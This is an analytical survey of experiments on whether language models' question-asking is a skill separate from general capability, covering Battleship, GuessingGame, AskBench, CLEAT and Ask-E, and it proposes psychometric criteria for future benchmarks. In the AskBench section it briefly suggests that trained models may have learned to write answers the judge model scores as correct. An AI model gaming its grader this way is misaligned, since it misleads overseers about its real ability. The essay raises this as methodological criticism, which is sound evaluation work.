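A more informative way to test whether asking and problem solving depend on the same ability is to change how one model asks questions and then retest it. Comparing different models can't settle this, because a stronger model differs from a weaker one in many ways at once. Suppose a model obtains 30% of the missing facts before training and 70% after, while its algebra score stays at 60%. Asking and algebra would then be at least partly separable, however strongly they correlate across models.

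If a model's question-asking and problem-solving scores both rise after training, the cause is harder to identify. The two tasks may share an ability that training improved, or the training may have included practice at solving problems. If the model improves only on the test it trained for, it may have learned the habits this test rewards. It may also have started asking questions it could already have asked, since a sentence in the prompt can change how readily a model asks.

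### Calculating the best question in Battleship

Grand and colleagues changed how models ask questions without retraining them. In their version of Battleship, an eight-by-eight board hides four ships, each two to five squares long. The Captain may ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The Spotter sees the whole board and answers the questions. When models were tested as Captain, GPT-5 always played the Spotter, so every model got answers of similar quality.

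The researchers added a program that chooses among questions the model proposes. It samples boards that fit what the Captain knows so far, out of about a billion possible ones. The model proposes up to ten questions, and each becomes a short piece of code that gives the answer for any board. The program then calculates each question's expected information gain as

H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1).

Here p is the probability of a "yes" according to the sampled boards, H is the entropy of a yes/no outcome, and 0.1 is the Spotter's assumed error rate. A question whose answer is "yes" for 30% of the boards has an expected gain of 0.46 bits, not far below the maximum of 0.53. After the reply, the program gives more weight to boards that agree with it but keeps the others in case the reply was wrong.

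Two further steps replace the model's other decisions. One fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. The other asks a question only if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer exceeds the current chance. If the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting, this rule allows a question expected to raise it to 55% but not one expected to raise it to 52%.

Choosing questions this way raised the expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, reaching 94% of the maximum. The share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions in the first place. They also asked about eight of the 15 questions allowed per game, while the weaker models used nearly all of them.

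But better questions alone hardly improved play. The targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, rose by less than 0.03 for the two weaker models. With all three steps, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.450 to 0.782 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.716 for GPT-5 on its own. Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. A player wins by needing fewer shots than the opponent on the same board, and questions don't count as shots.

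Most of this gain comes from the added program. Llama-4-Scout's weights did not change, and without the program it would go back to losing. The program relies on a board generator that the researchers wrote for this game, and nobody has an equivalent for most conversations. The method did work in a second game, Guess Who?, where the question and move steps raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%.

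The program can only choose from questions that the model proposes, so Llama-4-Scout must be able to come up with informative ones. It was much worse at telling which of them were informative. This is the reverse of the result in *Re-Search*, where weak and strong models chose about equally well and differed mainly in the questions they thought of. Choosing may be harder in Battleship because comparing two questions means working out their answers across a huge number of boards.

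The most important result for the correlation with general capability is that a program costing little to run put the weakest model ahead of the strongest, although choosing questions or moves in this way didn't significantly improve GPT-5's play. A low score in this game therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't contribute good questions to a larger system.

### Rules about how to ask

*GuessingGame* tests a simpler change, adding rules about the kinds of question a model may ask. The model has up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object, with no list of candidates. Each version of the experiment has 858 games, one per object. Without the added rules, Llama-3.3-70B found the object in 39.4% of games.

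The model often wasted turns on similar questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, in New York or in Germany. The researchers sorted questions into five types, including questions about physical attributes and about location. When they banned two questions of the same type in a row, the success rate rose to 80.0%. Another rule required open-ended questions, such as "What is it made of?", until the player was ready to guess. This rule raised the success rate to 97.4% and cut the average number of questions in successful games from 23.3 to 8.3.

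| Model | No extra rule | Open-ended questions required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74.1% | 87.3% |

For comparison, two volunteers new to the game found 89% of the objects in their 80 games.

One rule took Llama from 35 points behind Gemini to 10 points ahead. The rule added no knowledge, and Llama was already allowed to ask open-ended questions, though only about 6% of its questions were open-ended. Its low score without the rule therefore came more from habit than from a lack of ability.

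However, the rule also gives the model a strategy that the researchers worked out by studying earlier games. Finding a good strategy is part of asking well, and a model that needs this rule might do just as badly in the next unfamiliar game. Open-ended questions also get longer answers. Once a player knows what an object is made of and what it is for, the player mostly has to recognize it from a description.

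The paper also reports that a question's information gain predicts how long the game will last, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with 43% fewer turns. Because there is no list of candidates, the researchers can't calculate information gain in the usual way. Instead, they have a language model list the concepts that each reply supports, such as "metal", and measure how far the weights on these concepts shift.

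By this formula, a new concept that receives 10% of the weight adds about 18 times as much as an existing concept that rises from 10% to 20%. The list starts empty, so new concepts are probably most common early in a game, and short games could have a high average even if their questions were no better. A second measure, based on a database of common knowledge, gives a reduction of 19%. Both figures are associations within games, so neither shows how much a better question would shorten a game. The experiments with rules are better evidence of cause.

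### Training a model to ask for missing details

Because training changes the model itself, researchers can check what else changes. *When and What to Ask* (February 2026) introduced AskBench, which turns ordinary test questions into conversations. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain. The incomplete version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. A hidden checklist contains the missing details, and a simulated user reveals them if the model asks.

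AskBench has 400 such problems, called AskMind, and another 400, called AskOverconfidence, in which the user confidently states something false. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model deals with every item on the checklist before answering.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from the rewards. At each turn before the last, the model gets 1 point for a question about everything on the checklist and 0.8 for a question about part of it. It loses 0.8 points for an irrelevant question and 2 for answering too early. It gets 1 point if its final answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.

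They also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The table shows both versions, with the scores as percentages:

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskMind, coverage | 21.4 | 57.9 | 67.9 |
| AskMind, correct answers | 33.2 | 42.5 | 61.5 |
| Math500 (mathematics) | 76.0 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
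| MedQA (medical exams) | 65.3 | 71.0 | 93.6 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 30.9 | 27.4 | 49.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.6 | 56.6 | 75.8 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 52.6 | 24.7 | 60.6 |

Reinforcement learning seems to have improved almost all the scores, but this may not show that asking and answering depend on the same abilities. Some of the scores on ordinary tests are hard to believe. A version trained on AskOverconfidence got 99.2% on MedQA, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The same judge model provided the rewards in training and graded these tests, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that it marks correct. The training also rewarded correct answers to mathematical and medical problems, so the models weren't trained only to ask questions.

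The improvement on AskMind is more credible. In a sample of 50 conversations, three judges agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was right, and the trained model kept its lead when a different judge graded the test. These checks didn't cover MedQA or the other ordinary tests.

The supervised version is the best evidence in these experiments that question-asking skill is separable from general capability. Its coverage rose by more than 36 points, while its average on the four exam-style tests rose by less than three. If asking for missing details depended mainly on the ability to solve problems, such a large gain in coverage should have come with a clearer gain on those tests. This version also wasn't trained on the judge's rewards, so it had less opportunity to learn what the judge scores highly.

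The divergence between question-asking and problem solving may mostly reflect readiness to ask, since every AskMind problem is incomplete and so favours a model that asks more often. The supervised model also asked an unnecessary question in 11% of conversations, up from almost none. Its HealthBench score fell by more than half, perhaps because it asked for details when it should have given advice.

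Results on other tests suggest that the reinforcement-learning version learned to do more than ask often. On mathematics problems adapted from *QuestBench*, its coverage rose from 38% to 84%, which requires asking about the right quantity. On a set of ordinary instructions, it asked about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but answered only 63% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 17 vague and 8 clear instructions, in which case it asked about five more vague instructions and directly answered three fewer clear ones.

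Part of the training's success comes from learning the rules of the test. In a stricter version of the test, the model's first reply must contain only a question or correction, and the second must be the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of the 400 AskOverconfidence problems and so scored 1%, although it corrected all the user's mistakes in about 74% of them. The model trained on this kind of problem scored 26%, mostly because it followed the format more often.

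### Training on information and training on usefulness

Researchers can also reward a model for how informative its questions are. Mazzaccara and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Here, the better output was the question with the higher expected information gain. The trained model asks better questions itself and no longer needs a program to choose them.

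Informative questions aren't always useful, though. Suppose a model has to guess how a fair coin landed, and can ask either how it landed or which of eight equally likely colours a wall is. Learning the colour gives the model 3 bits of information, and learning how the coin landed gives it only 1, but knowing the colour doesn't improve its 50% chance of guessing correctly.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore trains models on how useful their questions are. The method pauses a conversation and lists up to six details the model could ask about. It then plays out the rest of the conversation five times from that point. In two runs the model carries on without asking, and in the other three it first asks about one of two details. The value of a question is the average result after asking it minus the average result without asking.

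This value depends on the model as well as the question. A model gains nothing from a reply if it ignores it or would have succeeded without it. As training improves the model, the value of the same question can rise or fall, so the method keeps measuring it. The method uses these measurements to train both the main model and a small controller, which predicts a question's value and decides whether to ask it.

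CLEAT raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a set of travel-planning tasks from 26.7% to 63.7%, and its accuracy in judging whether an instruction was complete from 65.7% to 84.0%. A method that rewarded information about the user's goal raised the travel score to 43.8% but the accuracy only to 66.7%.

The model kept much of its gain when Huang and colleagues removed the controller. Its travel score fell only to 59.5%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement remained. On AskOverconfidence, accuracy had risen from 57.2% to 61.3% and fell to 59.1% without the controller, so a little less than half of the improvement remained. The model still had the list of possible details in these tests, but giving the untrained model the same list raised its travel score by less than two points.

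CLEAT also improved results on two games that it hadn't used in training, although they come from the same collection as the training games. On one of them, a version of Twenty Questions, the score rose from 49.1% to 57.7%.

Huang and colleagues compared three model sizes as well. These are the results on AskMind:

| Model size | Correct, untrained | Coverage, untrained | Correct, CLEAT | Coverage, CLEAT |
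|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 31.9% | 24.5% | 36.9% | 27.6% |
| 4 billion | 38.7% | 24.2% | 48.4% | 34.9% |
| 8 billion | 45.2% | 26.4% | 49.9% | 31.7% |

Larger models got better at answering these incomplete problems without getting much better at finding out what was missing. With CLEAT, the share of correct answers rose with model size, but coverage peaked at 34.9% at 4 billion parameters and then fell to 31.7%. That drop could be due to chance, since each figure is an average of only three runs that varied by a point or two. The pattern is clearer in the untrained models, where going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised the share of correct answers by 13 points and coverage by only two.

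The pattern is different on AskOverconfidence, where the user says something false. With CLEAT, coverage rises from 36% to 51% and then 60%. Knowledge may explain the difference, since a model can ask for a patient's age without knowing much medicine but has to know how a drug works to correct a false claim about it.

The CLEAT experiments didn't test the model on ordinary problems before and after training, so they can't show whether general ability stayed the same. Some of the improvement was in how the model used replies. When a user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane," the untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed, while the trained model chose flights with a single airline. This gain in understanding and tool use could also help on tasks where the model asks no questions.

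Other training has helped less. Post-training brought only modest gains on AR-Bench, and the Llama model trained on language games played the city-guessing game about as well as the original model.

### Training on writing problems

If asking and solving draw on the same ability, training a model to ask questions might make it better at solving problems. Pratt, Park and colleagues tested this in *Ask-E* with a different kind of question. A model has to write a mathematics problem that exactly one of two other models will solve. It can first try four problems on them and see their answers.

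In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote problems for two solvers, Ministral-3-3B and the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. Both found the last two digits of a large power and the tenth term of a sequence. Gemini then asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C avoid "AB". Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,584, but Ministral answered 1,393, which gave Gemini some information about where their abilities differed.

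Pratt and colleagues tested five models as problem writers. Each model had 1,900 sessions, ten with each possible pair of 20 solvers.

| Problem writer | One solver right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 44% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8% | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.6% | 51% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.1% | 63% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.6% | 71% | under 4% |

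Pratt and colleagues conclude that success correlates with general ability. The models' ranking broadly supports this, although there are only five models and the second and third tied. The weaker models mostly failed because they wrote problems that were too easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced no usable problem in about 8% of its sessions, so its score partly reflects trouble with the format or length limits.

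The answer key came from a separate copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-scoring model. If this copy handled Gemini's problems better than other models' problems, sessions in which neither solver matched the key should have been more common for the other models. The rate was 11% for Gemini and 7–12% for the next three models, so the key probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead.

The training experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and solvers that were no better than it at mathematics. The model earned 1 point if exactly one solver was right, 0.2 if both were, and lost 0.2 if neither was. Its own current version supplied the answer key, so nothing came from a stronger model. After 200 training steps, the researchers tested it on competition mathematics. The table gives its average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem:

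| Test | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Average accuracy over all 550 problems rose from 48.5% to 49.3%. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, isn't convincing by itself, because chance can easily move the average on a 30-problem test by two or three points. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly on three tests and stayed the same on AIME 2025. These results are consistent with a small real improvement.

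Even a real improvement might come from solving problems rather than from asking them. On every turn, the model is prompted to draft a problem and work through its solution, and training reinforces the whole response when the problem succeeds. This gives the model a lot of practice at solving problems, even though correct solutions aren't directly rewarded. Training it to write problems without solving them first would show how much of the improvement depends on this practice.

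Writing a problem also differs from asking for information, as in Marro and colleagues' mathematics contest. Trying out problems on the two solvers is closer to ordinary asking, because the model doesn't know in advance what they can do. But the reward depends only on the final problem, so the experiment can't show whether the model got better at finding out what the solvers can do.

Ask-E is therefore better evidence that solving problems shares an ability with writing good ones than with asking for missing facts. A model that can't solve a problem it writes can hardly judge how difficult it is. Asking for a patient's age takes much less diagnostic ability, which may be why supervised training on AskBench raised coverage so much with so little effect on exam scores.

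## What a benchmark would need to show to establish a distinct skill

The supervised AskBench model learned to ask about far more of the missing details while barely improving on exams, but it may mostly have become more likely to ask questions. To find out whether asking is a distinct skill, researchers need tests on which the three interpretations predict different results.

### What each interpretation predicts

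If asking questions is an application of general reasoning, equally capable models should be about equally good at it, apart from chance differences. Some might know more medicine and so ask patients better questions, but that advantage shouldn't extend to logic puzzles. It would be evidence against this interpretation if models that asked unusually good questions for their capability in one domain also did so in unrelated ones.

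If asking is a separate skill that improved over the same years as general capability, training a model to ask about logic problems should also improve its questions to patients, without making it much better at solving either kind of problem. If scores on reliable tests of asking no longer correlated with each other once researchers controlled for capability, that would be evidence against a separate skill.

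If question-asking scores correlate with general capability because of how the tests are designed, changing the design should weaken the correlation. Researchers could score the questions instead of the final answer, give every model the relevant medical knowledge, and restrict what the simulated user can say. If the correlation stayed just as high, the design probably wasn't responsible for it.

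Each of these interpretations can be partly right. For example, choosing a question might be ordinary reasoning, while judging when to interrupt a user might be a separate skill.

### Why the size of the correlation can't settle it

Two abilities can be distinct even if they are highly correlated. Suppose asking scores correlate at 0.9 with general capability and have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. Among models of equal capability, asking scores would still have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 6.5 points. If those differences reappear on other asking tests, they reflect something that the capability score leaves out; otherwise, they are noise. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases because it is 0.9 in both.

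A low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that question-asking is a distinct skill, because noise, ceiling effects and a narrow range of models all lower the correlation. A habit can also lower it, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to stop asking questions early in logic problems.

### Crossing skills with test methods

Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of personality and ability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating every score with every other.

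For example, parents and teachers could both rate a group of children for shyness and honesty. The two sets of shyness ratings should agree well. If a teacher's shyness ratings agree better with that teacher's honesty ratings than with the parents' shyness ratings, they probably reflect the teacher's overall opinion of each child.

Agreement between different measures of one trait is convergent evidence, and weaker agreement between measures of different traits is discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both criteria to claims about what language models can do.

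To apply the method here, researchers could test both asking and solving in logic and in medicine. The correlations in this table are invented, and each column shows what one possible explanation might produce:

| Pair of scores | Distinct asking skill | Separate logical and medical abilities | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in logic, asking in medicine | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Solving in logic, solving in medicine | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
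| Asking in logic, solving in logic | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asking in medicine, solving in medicine | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asking in logic, solving in medicine | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Asking in medicine, solving in logic | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If asking is a distinct skill, asking scores in one domain correlate more strongly with asking scores in the other (0.70) than with solving scores in the same domain (0.45). If one general ability explains both asking and solving, the two asking scores still correlate at 0.70, but no more strongly than asking and solving do within a domain. The correlation between the two asking scores therefore can't distinguish these cases on its own.

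*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a mathematical model of such patterns, x = Lf + e, where x is a language model's test scores, f is its underlying abilities, L is how much each test depends on each ability, and e is whatever is left, including noise. A distinct asking skill would be an ability in f that every asking test depends on much more than solving tests do.

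The pattern that suggests a distinct skill could also come from test format. Asking tests are usually conversations, often scored by a judge model, while solving tests are usually exams. Scores on two asking tests might therefore correlate because some models handle long conversations better or write in a style that the judge scores higher.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this risk is serious. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they estimated how much more closely two benchmarks correlate if they share a scoring format or are meant to measure the same thing. Sharing a format raised the correlation by about 0.28, and being meant to measure the same thing raised it by about 0.14. The second effect disappeared when they grouped scoring formats into just two categories, judge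 models and everything else.

One solution is to test solving in conversation too. The model would receive the missing facts one at a time, without having to choose what to ask, and then answer. If two asking tests still correlated more strongly with each other than with this solving test, the conversation format couldn't fully explain the difference.

Desai and colleagues also found that reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks for the same ability agree with each other. They checked this on individual test questions by predicting held-out results for pairs of benchmarks, using either one ability estimate per model or a separate estimate for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Using separate estimates improved AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a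 knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

The improvement was much larger, at 0.062, when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of answering harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Two tests of question-asking could show the same pattern if one contained only incomplete requests and the other only complete ones, because scores on both would depend heavily on how readily a model asks questions. Each test should therefore include both kinds of request.

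### Eight requirements

The asking score has to exclude the accuracy of the final answer. To check this, several models can answer from the same finished conversations, and the asking score should stay the same whichever model answers. Final sufficiency, or whether the facts obtained are enough to determine the answer, passes this check automatically when a program calculates it from those facts. The score should also count unnecessary questions, which final sufficiency ignores.

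Results need to be repeatable. To check this, researchers can split the problems randomly into two halves, score every model on both, and correlate the scores. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, so if the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full test is about 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.7 between the halves gives 0.82, which is probably good enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly split human ratings of model behaviour, repeatedly, then used Spearman's 1904 formula to correct its correlations for noise. A test of question-asking should also rank models similarly with a different simulated user and judge.

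Scores on question-asking tests should agree across formats and domains, in the pattern of the table's column for a distinct skill. These tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of solving, and researchers have to decide in advance by how much. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by over 0.40 on average. That rule can't work here without an adjustment for capability. If asking correlates with solving at 0.7, as ordinary benchmarks do with each other, asking tests would have to correlate with each other at more than 1.1, which is impossible. A smaller gap, with an interval that excludes zero, is more realistic.

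A benchmark needs to match every incomplete problem with complete versions that supply the missing information. It should compare models only on problems where they can solve all the complete versions. In the paint example, if a model can calculate the amount for one coat and for two but never asks how many the user wants, its error comes from not asking rather than from poor arithmetic.

A benchmark would need to show differences in question-asking between models that general capability and noise don't explain. Researchers can test for this by predicting each model's asking score from its capability score, separately in logic and in medicine, and checking whether models that beat the prediction in one domain tend to beat it in the other. The capability score should include long tasks so that it covers planning ability.

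Asking and capability scores together should also predict models' success in real work with people better than capability scores alone. Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with asking and at 0.7 with success, so capability alone explains 49% of the variation in success. If asking correlates with success at 0.6, adding the asking score raises the share explained to only 49.4%. If asking correlates with success at 0.75, the share rises to 59%.

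Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for agent-safety scores and found that none clearly improved predictions beyond those from MMLU and GPQA. To test question-asking, the tasks should come in pairs, one with a fact missing and one complete. A score that measures asking skill should improve predictions mainly for the incomplete tasks. If it improves them just as much for the complete tasks, it probably measures some part of general ability that the capability score doesn't capture.

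If asking is a distinct skill, training should affect it selectively. Researchers could take two copies of one model, train one to ask about incomplete logic problems and the other to solve complete ones for the same number of steps, and then test both skills in medicine. Each copy should improve more than the other at the skill it was trained on. The test should also include complete medical cases, where a model that had only become readier to ask would ask unnecessary questions.

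Finally, the study needs enough models from enough developers, and researchers need to specify the analysis in advance. If the true correlations match the invented column for a distinct skill, the study would need about 70 independent models to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that asking scores correlate more strongly across domains than they do with solving scores. Adding a third domain with the same correlations would reduce this to about 55. Related models add less evidence than independent ones, so a real study would need more.

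Fixing the analysis in advance matters because researchers can choose among many scores, prompts and sets of models. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but their notes had no independent timestamps, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore call all their analyses exploratory. A dated public registration would avoid this.

### How existing benchmarks compare

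Most benchmarks of any kind would fail several of these requirements. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and an argument that the design captured what users want could count as evidence. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

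This table marks the main published results of three question-asking benchmarks against the eight requirements:

| Requirement | QuestBench | AR-Bench | MT-InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score excludes answer accuracy | Yes, it marks the chosen question | Partly, but the number game scores closeness to the answer | Yes, through final sufficiency in three domains |
| Repeatable results | Partly: many problems, but some scores depend heavily on the prompt | Partly: the answerer was 96% accurate in one check, but each game has only 100 test puzzles | Partly: model answerers usually repeat their replies, and the main findings hold with other program answerers |
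| Agreement across formats and domains | Partly: four sets of problems in similar formats | Partly: three very different games | Partly: five domains, with uncertain agreement between logic and gene networks |
| Matched complete problems | Partly: solving one version is enough | No | Partly: mainly in logic |
| Variation left after removing capability | No | No | No |
| Prediction of real work beyond capability | No | No | No |
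| Selective response to training | No | Partly: it includes training, which helped little | No |
| Enough models and an analysis fixed in advance | No: 9 models, 3 developers | No: 8 models, 3 developers | No: 14 models in the paper's main logic comparisons, 3 developers, though the prompts were fixed in advance |

Li and colleagues designed QuestBench to test whether models can identify a missing fact, and *From Passive to Active Reasoning* introduced AR-Bench to measure how well models reason with incomplete information. Neither aim requires proof of a distinct skill. Such proof matters more for Huang and colleagues, who conclude from MT-InfoSeek that seeking information is distinct from generating answers. Their results show that final accuracy can hide large differences in the information models obtain, but not that those differences reflect a skill that carries over between domains.

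QuestBench's published scores allow a rough version of the crossed comparison. For the eight models tested with chain of thought, the rank correlation between asking scores on different problem sets averages 0.78 across logic, planning and word problems. The correlation between asking and solving scores on the same set averages 0.79. Adding the equations set, on which four of the eight models scored above 95%, lowers the first average to 0.55 but barely changes the second, which becomes 0.78.

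Similarly, in MT-InfoSeek, scores for asking questions in logic correlate more closely with scores for solving logic problems than with scores for asking questions about gene networks. Neither benchmark shows the pattern expected of a distinct skill. But with so few models, the true correlations could easily be different enough to produce that pattern.

### A feasible study

A better study could test about 80 models from at least 20 developers, with no more than eight from any one developer. Every model should be able to follow the instructions reliably, so that a few formatting failures don't create the correlation. Researchers would use the same reasoning settings for every measure.

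Desai and colleagues have already released their results for all 53 models, and suggest that developers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare. Their own tests took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which many research groups can afford. Conversations would take more compute per problem, but the study would need far fewer problems than their 56 benchmarks contain.

The study would cover logic, medicine and software repair, with 200 problems in each, half of them complete. In one version, models would choose a question from a list. In another, they would write their own questions to a user who can reveal only listed facts. They would also solve the complete problems, both as ordinary exam questions and with the facts arriving one at a time. A program would check whether each model had obtained enough information and count the unnecessary questions it had asked.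 The capability score would come from separate benchmarks.

Working with real people would be the most expensive part. If 80 independent models each did 100 tasks, half of them incomplete, and each task took ten minutes, the participants would need about 1,300 hours in total. With that many models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.31 between asking and success. To test the effects of training, researchers could train two copies of each of three open models from different developers, as described above.

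Before collecting any results, they would register a rule for interpreting them. They could conclude that asking is a distinct skill if all of these conditions held:

- Every asking score has a reliability of at least 0.8.
- Asking scores agree across domains more than asking agrees with solving within a domain, in both formats.
- Models that ask better than their capability predicts in one domain tend to do so in the others.
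- Asking scores improve predictions of success on incomplete tasks more than on complete ones.
- Training to ask in logic improves asking in medicine more than training to solve does.

For the comparisons across models, the researchers would calculate 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole developers, and each interval would have to exclude zero.

The rule should also include a criterion for evidence against a distinct skill. If the asking scores were reliable but the correlation remaining after controlling for capability had a confidence interval entirely below 0.3, any skill common to the domains would be too small to matter much. If the true correlation were zero, a test of 80 independent models would produce this result about three-quarters of the time. Any other combination of results would leave the question open. For example, asking might prove distinct in logic and medicine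 but not predict success with real users.

### The value of tests that track capability

A question-asking test can be worth running even if it fails most of these requirements, because a correlation with general capability doesn't measure how well models ask questions. If five models obtained enough information in 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% of conversations, their scores could correlate perfectly with capability, and all five would still be unfit to interview patients.

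Such tests can also show how models fail. In GPT-4o's failed situation puzzles on AR-Bench, 72% of the explanations included unsupported assumptions. In 61% of its failed number games, it misunderstood the feedback on its guesses. A developer couldn't identify either problem from a general capability score. Bean and colleagues recommend analyzing errors this way for every benchmark and checking whether the failures come from the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

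Developers can use the same measurements in training. CLEAT improved models by estimating how much each question helped, an approach that doesn't depend on whether the improvement came from a separate skill or from better reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks are barely distinguishable in Desai and colleagues' results, so discarding every test that doesn't measure a distinct ability would eliminate many benchmarks that researchers already find useful.
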